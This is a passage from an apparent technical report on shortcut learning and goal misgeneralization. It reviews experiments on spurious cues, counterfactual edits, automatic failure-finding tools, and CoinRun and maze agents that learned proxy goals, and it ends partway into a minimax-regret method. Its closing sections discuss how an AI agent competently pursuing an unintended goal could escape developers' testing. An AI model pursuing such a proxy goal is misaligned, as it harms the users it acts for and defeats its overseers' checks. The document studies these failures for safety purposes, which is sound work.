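Alavi explains this with the linear model of independent cues in which treated shortcuts get zero weight. Every other cue has a strength $s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is how often it agrees with the label in training. It adds that amount to the classifier's score for the correct answer if it agrees with the label, and subtracts it if it disagrees. Let $U$ be the set of untreated shortcuts and $F$ the set of shortcuts that mislead in a given group of images. If the core feature is correct, the total score, or *margin*, for that group is

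$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\in U,\ j\notin F}s_j-\sum_{j\in U,\ j\in F}s_j.$$

The classifier is right exactly when $M>0$.

Suppose the bird has strength 1.0, the background 1.5 and a watermark 1.2, meaning that they agree with the label in about 73%, 82% and 77% of training photographs. The margins are as follows.

| Photographs | Nothing treated | Background treated | Watermark treated | Both treated |
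|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleading | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Only background misleading | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only watermark misleading | 1.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Both misleading | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Before treatment, a waterbird on water with a landbird's watermark has a margin of 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the classifier is right. The background is a bad reason to call the bird a waterbird, but it offsets the misleading watermark. Treating the background removes that support, so the margin falls to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. In general, treating shortcut $j$ makes the classifier go from right to wrong on a group when $j$ had supported the correct label for that group and $0<M\leq s_j$.

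The worst group is always the one in which every untreated shortcut misleads. Its margin is the core strength minus the strengths of all the untreated shortcuts, so treating a shortcut means its strength is no longer subtracted. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls in this model as more shortcuts are treated. In the example, treating the background raises the worst group's margin from −1.7 to −0.2.

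That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the worst margin can improve without any gain in accuracy. Margins of −1.7 and −0.2 both mean that the model misclassifies every photograph in the group, so worst-group accuracy is zero before and after treating only the background. The number of failing groups also rises from one to two.

The model also suggests that "increased reliance" can be misleading. The classifier gives the watermark the same weight before and after treatment, and accuracy falls only because the background no longer compensates for it. In real networks, reliance itself can also grow. In one of Alavi's runs, changing a faint pattern of stripes moved the network's score by 0.08 on average before Alavi treated three other shortcuts, and by 2.97 afterward.

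Alavi proves the same rule for noise-free data, where a cue's strength depends on how large it is in the input instead of how often it is right. In simulations of the noisy version with three shortcuts, 98.4% of the losses that the rule predicted occurred when every training example was edited. When only half the examples were edited, the treated shortcuts kept some of their weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Partial editing can therefore avoid some of the harm, but it leaves the named shortcut partly in use.

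### Tests on real networks

Alavi tried this on photographs similar to the report's running example. The background matched the bird in 95% of the photographs, and a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark agreed with the label in 90%. The network was pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% after ordinary training. Treating only the background raised it to 93.4%, treating only the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and treating both raised it to 98.2%.

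As the rule predicts, some groups lost accuracy. Treating the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Treating the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading. These losses are small compared with the gains in the worst group, so a designer who had thought only of backgrounds would still have been right to treat them.

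The results were much worse in a test with small pictures of cats and dogs. Alavi added four shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and a faint striped grating. Each agreed with the label in 95% of the training pictures. The animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on pictures with the same mix as the training set and 0.0% on its worst group.

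Alavi trained networks with all 16 possible combinations of treated shortcuts and tested each on all 16 combinations of misleading ones.

| Shortcuts treated | Worst-group accuracy, averaged over combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| One | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.7% |
| Three | 6.3% |
| Four | 70.9% |

Treating three shortcuts helped little when the fourth was left unnamed. When every shortcut except the border was treated, accuracy was 0.0% on pictures where the border was misleading. Average accuracy over all 16 groups was 51.1% after ordinary training, between 50.0% and 55.8% with three shortcuts treated, and 72.4% with all four treated. Treating all four also lowered accuracy on the training mix from 99.2% to 73.0%, because the network had lost cues that were usually right and could use only the animal.

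Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and the additive rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of those changes. When the newly treated shortcut had been helping and an untreated one was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

The rule was less accurate about groups whose misleading shortcuts Alavi had already treated. Under the rule, their accuracy should not have changed, but it fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi removed the last shortcut. Until then, helpful shortcuts had led the network to the right answer on some pictures in which it misjudged the animal. Worst-group accuracy also fell twice by small but significant amounts, each under one point and from a level already close to zero. The average margin in the worst group rose every time.

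A larger version of the test shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. Alavi increased the number of shortcuts from four to eight but treated only the original four.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Four shortcuts treated |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Only treated shortcuts misleading | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Only untreated shortcuts misleading | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| All four untreated shortcuts misleading | 17.0% | 0.0% |

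Developers who knew only about the treated shortcuts would test for those and find a perfect score, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures. The 42.4-point drop appears only on pictures they would have no reason to make. Of the 15 groups in which only untreated shortcuts were misleading, 11 lost accuracy and none gained, so training the network not to rely on four shortcuts did not stop it from relying on the rest.

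Alavi's own run of UrbanCars shows the same kind of trade-off. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. Here it used group labels only to choose when to stop training. JTT cut the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the drop for misleading objects from 10.1 to 16.4. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

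Whether the results were mild or severe depended mainly on the strength of the core feature. Losing some accidental support from other cues does less harm to a network that already recognises birds well than to one that barely recognises cats. Better pretraining helps because it strengthens the core feature. On the bird photographs with two shortcuts, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 54.7% for a small image network and 85.4% for a large version of CLIP, though even the large model kept using the shortcuts.

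Bad edits also do more harm when only some of the shortcuts are treated. In some of the edited photographs, Alavi deliberately pasted in a bird of the wrong class and kept the old label, which teaches the network that the bird is an unreliable cue. When only the background was treated, making 5% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both shortcuts were treated, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% with 10% of the edits bad.

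### Edits that cover part of the core feature

Edits that change the core feature and flip the label don't require anyone to list the shortcuts, which seems to avoid these problems. But the core feature often has several parts, and editors may change only some of them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studies the effect of leaving the other parts unchanged.

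Their main example is language inference, where a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can take the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from the premise, and turn it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears under both labels, just as an irrelevant word would. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to rely only on verbs and then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

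Joshi and He formalise this with a linear model. The core features and the shortcuts carry equally strong signals, and the edits change only some of the core features, which carry a share $m$ of the core signal. The model ends up giving zero weight to both the shortcuts and the unedited core features. The *error* is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal predictor that uses all the core features and no shortcuts, on data where the shortcuts carry no information.

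Proposition 1 in the paper concludes that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when $m$ is below $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.77. Working through the definitions in the paper seems to give a lower threshold. The errors come out as

$$E_{\text{no edits}}=\frac16,\qquad E_{\text{incomplete}}=\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

and these are equal at $m=\tfrac12$. The conclusion survives with either number. Edits that cover a quarter of the core signal give an error of 0.30, compared with about 0.17 for no edits, while edits that cover all of it give an error of zero.

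To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either 700 originals and an edited version of each, or 1,400 originals. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with different types of edit.

| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Changed quantities | Negations | Deletions |
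|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited originals | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| With insertion edits | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With phrase-replacement edits | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14.3 points on negations. Training on phrase replacements, a broader type of edit, did much less harm and improved accuracy in three of these five columns. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types in a separate experiment, keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. On a set of yes-or-no questions, even training on word replacements alone improved accuracy on every other type of edit they tested.

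Editors can also introduce shortcuts. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis false, and people who write inference examples already tend to do it. The human edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction, even though the editors had instructions to change only what was necessary. On test examples designed to break that link, accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited examples and 49.6% after training on edited ones.

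These results contrast with those in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020). In their earlier work on film reviews, editing reviews to flip their labels had largely stopped a simple classifier from treating "horror" as a negative word and "romance" as a positive one.

The follow-up study tested whether people can pick out the words that matter outside film reviews. A simple classifier trained on about 1,700 film reviews scored 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. People had marked passages in the film reviews as evidence for the label. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced those passages with random words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on Yelp fell by about 28.7 points. When they instead replaced everything except those passages, accuracy on Yelp rose by 1.5 points and accuracy on film reviews fell by about 10, so the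 unmarked words had helped only on film reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues also compared the human edits with reviews that software had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. BERT, another pretrained language model, scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews after training with the human edits than with the automatic ones, and 1.9 to 9.5 points higher on Yelp reviews.

The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Human edits can be better than software's edits and still be less useful than the same number of fresh examples, which is the alternative Joshi and He consider. The tasks also differ. An editor has to change most of the opinion words to reverse a film review, because a leftover "excellent" would spoil the result, whereas changing one word is enough to reverse a hypothesis. So the edits probably cover most of the core feature in reviews but much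 less of it in language inference. Edits for a goal such as "arrange what Alice prefers", which involves many considerations, would probably be closer to those in language inference.

### From misleading cues to unintended goals

By planting shortcuts, researchers can measure how a system behaves when a cue that nobody told the training method about stops being reliable, which developers normally cannot do. But the researchers also decide how strong that cue is. Alavi screened several versions of the added shortcuts and chose ones that the network would use, because it ignored some of the weaker ones. The large drops therefore show how much damage an unnamed shortcut can do, but not how often this will happen.

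The experiments are also easier than the hardest cases the objection covers. Each shortcut in the cat and dog pictures predicted the wrong label about 5% of the time, so the training data contained some evidence against each one. The original levels of CoinRun contained no evidence against running right, because it always worked.

It is less clear whether the additive rule applies to goals. A classifier combines its cues into one answer, and a useful cue can compensate for a misleading one. An agent might combine learned tendencies similarly. Suppose Alice's assistant has learned both to book restaurants and to avoid annoying her. During a pandemic, the second tendency might stop it from pressing her to eat out. If its developers regard that tendency as flattery and train it away, they may remove the only check on the first. This would resemble the loss of accidental support that Alavi found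 in images, but none of these experiments involves an agent, so the comparison remains an analogy.

Classifiers also cannot show the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, which is what makes such a goal dangerous. A network that mistakes a truck for a city car has made one error, whereas a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still plays well enough to finish the level. Testing for that requires putting agents in situations where the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behavior.

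## Tests of tools that find failing groups automatically

One reply to the objection is that nobody has to foresee a proxy, because the model's mistakes will reveal it. For example, a classifier that relies on backgrounds will misclassify waterbirds on land. Developers can collect such mistakes and either retrain the model on them or work out what they have in common. Methods of both kinds have done well on benchmarks, and one method has beaten others that use group labels. But these methods work only if the proxy misleads the model often enough in the data developers have, and the designers of at least one benchmark made sure that it did.

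### Retraining on the mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a simple method, JTT:

1. Train an ordinary network, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
3. Multiply the weight of every image in $E$ by a factor $\lambda$.
4. Train a second network on the reweighted images.

The second network therefore minimises

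$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ for images in $E$ and 1 for all others.

Training stops early because a large network can eventually fit every training image, which would leave the error set empty. A network stopped early has usually learned the easy cue but not the exceptions to it. In the bird photographs, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land.

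The particular images in the error set hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So JTT works much like reweighting by group, using mistakes as a rough substitute for group labels.

JTT trains without group labels, but choosing its settings can require them. The settings are a stopping time, a value for $\lambda$, a learning rate and a penalty on large parameters. On the bird photographs, JTT did well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with fewer or more. Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images, with Learning from Failure and Group DRO for comparison.

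| Method | Settings chosen by | Bird photographs | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure | Worst-group accuracy | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Learning from Failure | Average accuracy | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| JTT | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| JTT | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy | 91.4% | 88.9% |

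Both methods did worse than ordinary training when the validation data had no group labels. The comparison slightly favors ordinary training, because its settings were chosen with group labels. Even so, JTT lost most of its advantage.

On the bird photographs, JTT reached 86.9% accuracy with only 119 labelled validation images, although accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner must know about any spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly, which may be hard in real applications.

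### Retraining only the last layer

Some methods keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains this layer on images the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from each group. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, DFR gets results similar to Group DRO. DFR needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO, but someone still has to name the groups to balance them.

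Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, do without group labels even in validation. Their method starts with held-out images of different classes that the network puts in the same class, such as waterbirds and landbirds that it calls waterbirds. Whatever these images share is probably not what defines a waterbird. The method represents the shared content by a few directions in the network's internal features, which form the columns of a matrix $A$. It projects each image's features $v$ onto those directions:

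$$s=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

The method adjusts $A$ until the last layer gives the same answer from the suspected shortcut $s$ alone as from the full features $v$, while keeping $s$ close to $v$. It then retrains the last layer to do well on $v$ and badly on $s$ by minimising $\lambda L(v)/L(s)$, where $L$ is the average loss. Zheng and colleagues choose the settings by accuracy on the worst class, so they need to know which images show waterbirds but not which backgrounds they have. On a set of chest X-rays with groups based on race and gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 75.0%.

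Alavi compared several of these methods on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts. All the methods used the same pretrained network.

| Method | Labels used besides the training classes | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 20.0% |
| EIIL, which invents environments from a reference model's behaviour | None | 25.1% |
| JTT | Group labels in validation | 71.2% |
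| Group DRO | Group labels in training and validation | 80.5% |
| DFR | Group labels in validation | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | Class labels in validation | 88.5% |

ShortcutProbe did slightly better than DFR although nobody told it about either shortcut, which is the best result for the reply so far. The ranking is rough because Alavi did not search for the best settings for each method. For example, Alavi's version of JTT reached 80.6% on the bird photographs, compared with 86.7% in the original work.

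But ShortcutProbe got a lot of help from the validation images. Although it is never given group labels, someone who knew both shortcuts had balanced the data it learns from. In the UrbanCars training set, both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of images. The validation set has equal numbers of images for every combination of car, background and object, so both cues are misleading in 25% of its images and at least one is misleading in 75%.

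Alavi's results on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which the breed correlates with the location, suggest that ShortcutProbe helps little when the network makes few mistakes on the images the method uses. Spawrious has no official validation set, so Alavi held out a fifth of the training images, in which the shortcut is as reliable as in the rest. On the harder of two versions, the ordinary network made at most five mistakes per class on those images, and ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.7%, slightly below the 34.1% of ordinary training. On the easier version, with one to nine mistakes per class, ShortcutProbe and ordinary training both scored 55.1%, while Group DRO reached 80.1% with group labels. Zheng and colleagues found that ShortcutProbe also barely helped on the bird photographs when they took its images from the training set, which the network already classified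 almost perfectly.

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) object that a model's mistakes may not reflect the shortcut, and that a model which fits its training data perfectly makes no mistakes to learn from. They look instead for clusters in the network's internal features. In a network trained to recognise blond hair, photographs of people without blond hair formed separate clusters for bearded people and young people, although the network had never received those labels. Their method extracts a smaller network from the original and trains it to bring images of the same class together and separate images that share a suspected shortcut. On three datasets, it had higher worst-group accuracy than the other methods they tested that need no group labels.

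This approach can work even if the model makes no mistakes, but it needs variation within each class. If every waterbird in the data were on water and every landbird on land, the background would not divide either class into clusters.

### Finding a failing group and naming it

Retraining can weaken a shortcut without anyone learning what it was. Other tools search for *failure slices*, sets of examples that share a describable property and on which the model does badly. For instance, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. A useful tool would group the missed cases that had no drain, so that a doctor could see what was wrong with the model.

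Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, does this in three steps. It begins by converting every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model such as CLIP that places images and matching text close together. Then it groups the images by maximising

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is a slice, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. Images end up in the same slice if they look alike and the model makes the same kind of mistake on them. A larger $\gamma$ gives more importance to the mistakes and less to appearance. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the class, and searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference.

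Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity to measure how often such tools succeed. Each test had a dataset, a model and at least one group on which the model was known to do badly. The groups were rare subclasses, sets of examples with many wrong labels, or sets of examples that broke a correlation the model might rely on.

Domino found the failing group in 36% of the tests, about 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. On photographs with a broken correlation, its top phrase named the group or a synonym 41% of the time. These are good results for an automatic search over thousands of phrases. But a 64% miss rate is high, given that the groups were present in the data and had simple names. A group based on an unforeseen proxy might have neither advantage.

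Domino's clustering was worse at finding groups that break a correlation, which reveal shortcuts, than a simple baseline that sorted images by their true label and the model's answer. The baseline probably did better because a strong shortcut causes a large share of the mistakes, so the landbirds that the model calls waterbirds are mostly landbirds on water. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give practitioners a false sense of security about failures it did not find.

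### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is a set of images, and someone has to decide what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They trained an ordinary network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any shortcuts. For five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli, they produced slices with Domino and with PlaneSpot, which also clusters images by appearance and error but uses a different embedding and clustering method. They used random collections of the network's mistakes as a baseline.

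Fifteen computer science students then looked at 12 slices each, with 20 images per slice, and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. One hypothesis was that it missed broccoli on pizza. For each of the 180 hypotheses, Johnson and colleagues searched for new photographs that matched the description, and they found at least 15 photographs for 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general.

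| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images per slice that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random mistakes was not statistically significant. Students also found the slices from both tools easier to describe than the random mistakes, but this did not make their descriptions more accurate. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two tools.

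Johnson and colleagues suggest a reason. The tools look for sets of images with a high error rate, so they may pick out a group's mistakes and leave out the images the network got right. Suppose a network detects 90% of trains in snow. A tool could still fill a slice with snowy trains the network missed, and anyone who saw it would blame the snow.

Three students saw each slice. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the slices from the tools, and all three gave different explanations for 30%. A team would therefore need to check its explanations on new data. The study measured how many explanations were right, but not how many of the network's failures the students never came across, and nobody had a complete list of those failures.

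Checking an explanation requires more examples of the right kind, and language models can help collect them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who suspects that a toxicity filter makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. The developer enters the word "Muslim", and a language model marks every comment in the dataset as related to it or not. This finds comments about Saudi Arabia or Turkey that a search for the word would miss.

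Yang and colleagues looked at 20 popular projects for evaluating models on text and found that developers had divided their data almost entirely by existing labels or by simple properties such as length. Their tool makes it much easier to test ideas that are harder to program, but the developer still has to suspect a particular weakness first.

### Letting language models propose the shortcut

Alavi's mistake-driven procedure automates that part too. For each class, it compares a set of held-out images that the network misclassified or only narrowly got right with the set of training images that it classified most confidently. A vision-language model captions every image, CLIP measures which concepts are more common in one set than in the other, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. The procedure then discards hypotheses about the object itself, because the aim is to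 find misleading context.

For city cars, the proposed cues included rural landscapes and animals, which match the two real shortcuts, but also cloudy skies and "surreal elements". The procedure tests each cue by editing images to add or remove it and measuring how much the network's score changes. If the score changes enough and a sample of the edits passes an audit, the procedure retrains the network on edited images.

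Alavi ran two versions. In one, a language model matched each proposal to a ready-made library of exact edits, such as swapping the background. In the other, an image generator made the edits from a written instruction. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with dashes where no exact edits exist.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Edits from a hand-written list | Procedure with library | Procedure with generated edits |
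|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Blond hair | 44.8% | – | – | 42.8% |
| Dogs, easier version | 55.1% | – | – | 73.2% |
| Dogs, harder version | 34.1% | – | – | 46.5% |

With the library, the procedure did as well as a person who had listed the shortcuts, and better than DFR, JTT and Group DRO on all three datasets.

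Generated edits are a better test of whether mistakes can reveal an unlisted shortcut, because the library already listed the right edits. They helped on every dataset except blond hair, even on the harder dog pictures, where ShortcutProbe had failed. The network had made almost no mistakes on the held-out dogs, so most of the useful information must have come from images it barely got right. In another test, Alavi replaced the known mistakes with images that the network was unsure about or that two networks disagreed on. With exact edits, this version identified the same shortcuts in all nine runs without labels for the held-out images, so the reply does not depend entirely on outright mistakes.

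The gap between the library and the generated edits came mainly from the editing. On the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. The watermark was a worse problem, because none of the three runs with generated edits treated it. In one run, the language models never proposed it, and after the background had been treated, a trial second round produced 16 more hypotheses about backgrounds and none about watermarks. With exact edits, the procedure found the watermark, though in one run only after treating the background.

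On the photographs of faces, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, the procedure had a different problem. In one run it correctly proposed that men were a source of trouble, but many of the edits meant to change a person's gender also appeared to change the hair or the person's identity, so the audit rejected them. Identifying a shortcut is of limited use if nobody can change it without changing the core feature. The run went ahead with edits to beards and sports stadiums and reached only 35.0%. In the other two runs the audit rejected every proposal, so the procedure returned the ordinary network.

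In 10 of 30 cases, Alavi's original test counted a meaningless edit, such as replacing one land background with another, as evidence of a shortcut. This happened because the procedure selects images with extremely high or low scores, and almost any large edit moves those scores back towards the middle. When Alavi required each edit to have more effect than a meaningless edit of the same kind, these false alarms disappeared and all the real shortcuts still passed.

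A test can miss shortcuts too, especially when there are several. In the cat and dog pictures with eight added shortcuts, changing one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that looked only for changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. If auditors change one feature at a time and the answer stays the same, they cannot conclude that the model ignores that feature.

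### When an edit changes the core feature

The audit exists because bad edits can do more harm than no edits, as in Alavi's test with pasted-in birds of the wrong class. An image generator could accidentally cause the same problem if, while replacing the background, it also turned a waterbird into a landbird and the label stayed the same.

In the linear model of independent cues, Alavi calculates how many bad edits the training can tolerate. Let $p$ be how often the core feature agrees with the label, and let $R$ be the combined strength of all the untreated shortcuts. With equally common classes, the classifier gets every group right as long as the share of bad edits is below

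$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},$$

where $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. If there is only one untreated shortcut, $\sigma(R)$ is simply how often it agrees with the label.

If a core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and an untreated watermark agrees 80% of the time, the limit on bad edits is (0.95 − 0.80)/0.90, or about 17%. If the watermark agrees 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 6%. If every shortcut has been treated, the limit rises to 50%. An unforeseen shortcut therefore lowers the share of bad edits that developers can tolerate, and they cannot calculate by how much because they do not know about the shortcut.

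Accuracy in real networks can break down earlier than predicted. For the birds with watermarks, Alavi predicted limits of 10% with only the background treated and 50% with both shortcuts treated, but accuracy broke down well below those limits. A corrected formula that accounts for one class making up only 21% of the images gives 3% and 21%, close to the observed results. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail.

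Bad edits are most dangerous when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Suppose both the bird and the watermark match the label in every original photograph, and one bad edit adds a landbird with the label "waterbird" and a waterbird's watermark. The watermark is now the only one of the two that matches the label in every example. Under fairly mild conditions on the other edits, a linear classifier trained until it fits every example ends up ignoring the bird entirely. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights made the classifier more tolerant of bad edits, and including even one genuine photograph with the wrong watermark also helps.

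Automatic checks can miss bad edits. Alavi trained a network to generate image edits that would change a classifier's answer, and used CLIP to check that the animal was still recognisable. On the cat and dog pictures, the network learned to cover 70% to 99% of the image with stripes and coloured textures, and CLIP accepted most of these edits. CLIP accepted 79% of all edits that had altered the cat or dog and 92% of those that had altered a bird. After retraining on the accepted edits, worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs stayed at zero. CLIP also makes more mistakes when the background is misleading, so it may rely on the same shortcut it is meant to help remove.

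In a trial with one image generator, between 39% and 81% of the accepted edits to pictures of birds and cars had altered the bird or car itself. When the software pasted the original object back after each edit, the figure fell to zero. This works because a bird or a car occupies its own part of the picture. There is no comparable way to cut "what Alice prefers" out of a conversation, edit everything else, and put it back.

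### Failures too rare to sample

All of these tools depend on the data developers give them. If relying on the proxy never causes a mistake in the held-out data, there is no failure slice to find. Answers that the model gets right by a small margin can help when a proxy varies a little, but not when it never varies.

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of real cases are distinguishing cases, where the proxy and the intended goal come apart, and that developers test $n$ cases drawn independently from the same source. The chance that they see no distinguishing case is

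$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}.$$

If 1 case in 10,000 is distinguishing, the figures are as follows.

| Cases tested | Expected distinguishing cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A single distinguishing case is rarely enough, because it looks like an isolated mistake and a clustering tool needs several similar cases to form a group. Johnson and colleagues required 15 matching photographs to check a hypothesis. Developers would need to test about 219,000 cases at this rate to have a 95% chance of collecting 15 distinguishing ones.

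Developers also do not know $q$. If they test 10,000 cases and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to about 300 failures per million uses. That would be excellent for a bird classifier, but whether it is acceptable for an assistant that can spend money or send messages on someone's behalf depends on how bad each failure is. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal may do much more damage in one case than a classifier does with one wrong label.

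The calculation makes two assumptions that favour these tools. It assumes that developers recognise a failure when they see it. A mislabelled photograph is easy to spot because someone has recorded the right answer, but an assistant's decision may look reasonable to anyone who does not know what the user wanted. The calculation also assumes that an agent's failures are related to its goal, which they may not be. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent might lose to an enemy or miss a jump. A tool that sorted thousands of those failures would find groups involving enemies and jumps, but none would reveal that the agent was running to the right and not to the coin.

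It also assumes that distinguishing cases turn up at a steady rate, which isn't true of conditions that affect everyone at once. Before the pandemic, the developers of Alice's assistant could have sampled a million restaurant bookings without finding one that a pandemic had made a bad idea. A few months later, most bookings might have been wrong.

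## Experiments that search for revealing situations

If a failure is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing, developers can try to create the situation that would reveal it. The simplest way is to vary the training levels at random and hope that some variations separate the intended goal from any proxy. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, where their agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level and ignore the coin. When they trained new agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, the failure became much less common, and raising the percentage reduced it further.

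The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had long stopped being a reliable guide. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere. Neither experiment gives a way to predict how much variation a new task will need.

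In both games the researchers knew which object to move, but they did not have to know exactly what the agent had learned. Moving the coin exposes the failure whether the agent learned to "run right" or "run to the wall". To find out which goal their CoinRun agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues had to build another test, a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

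The test also showed that two parts of the agents had learned different proxies. The actor, which chooses actions, had learned "move right". The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned "get to the wall". Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. A designer who had guessed one of these proxies in advance would still have missed the other.

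### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Varying levels at random mostly produces levels that don't reveal a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead search for levels in which the agent earns much less reward than it could, and train the agent on those levels more often. The search does not require anyone to specify the proxy.

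In their setting, a *level* $\theta$ is one complete situation, such as a maze with the walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward it can expect in that level under the goal $R$. The policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, is then

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

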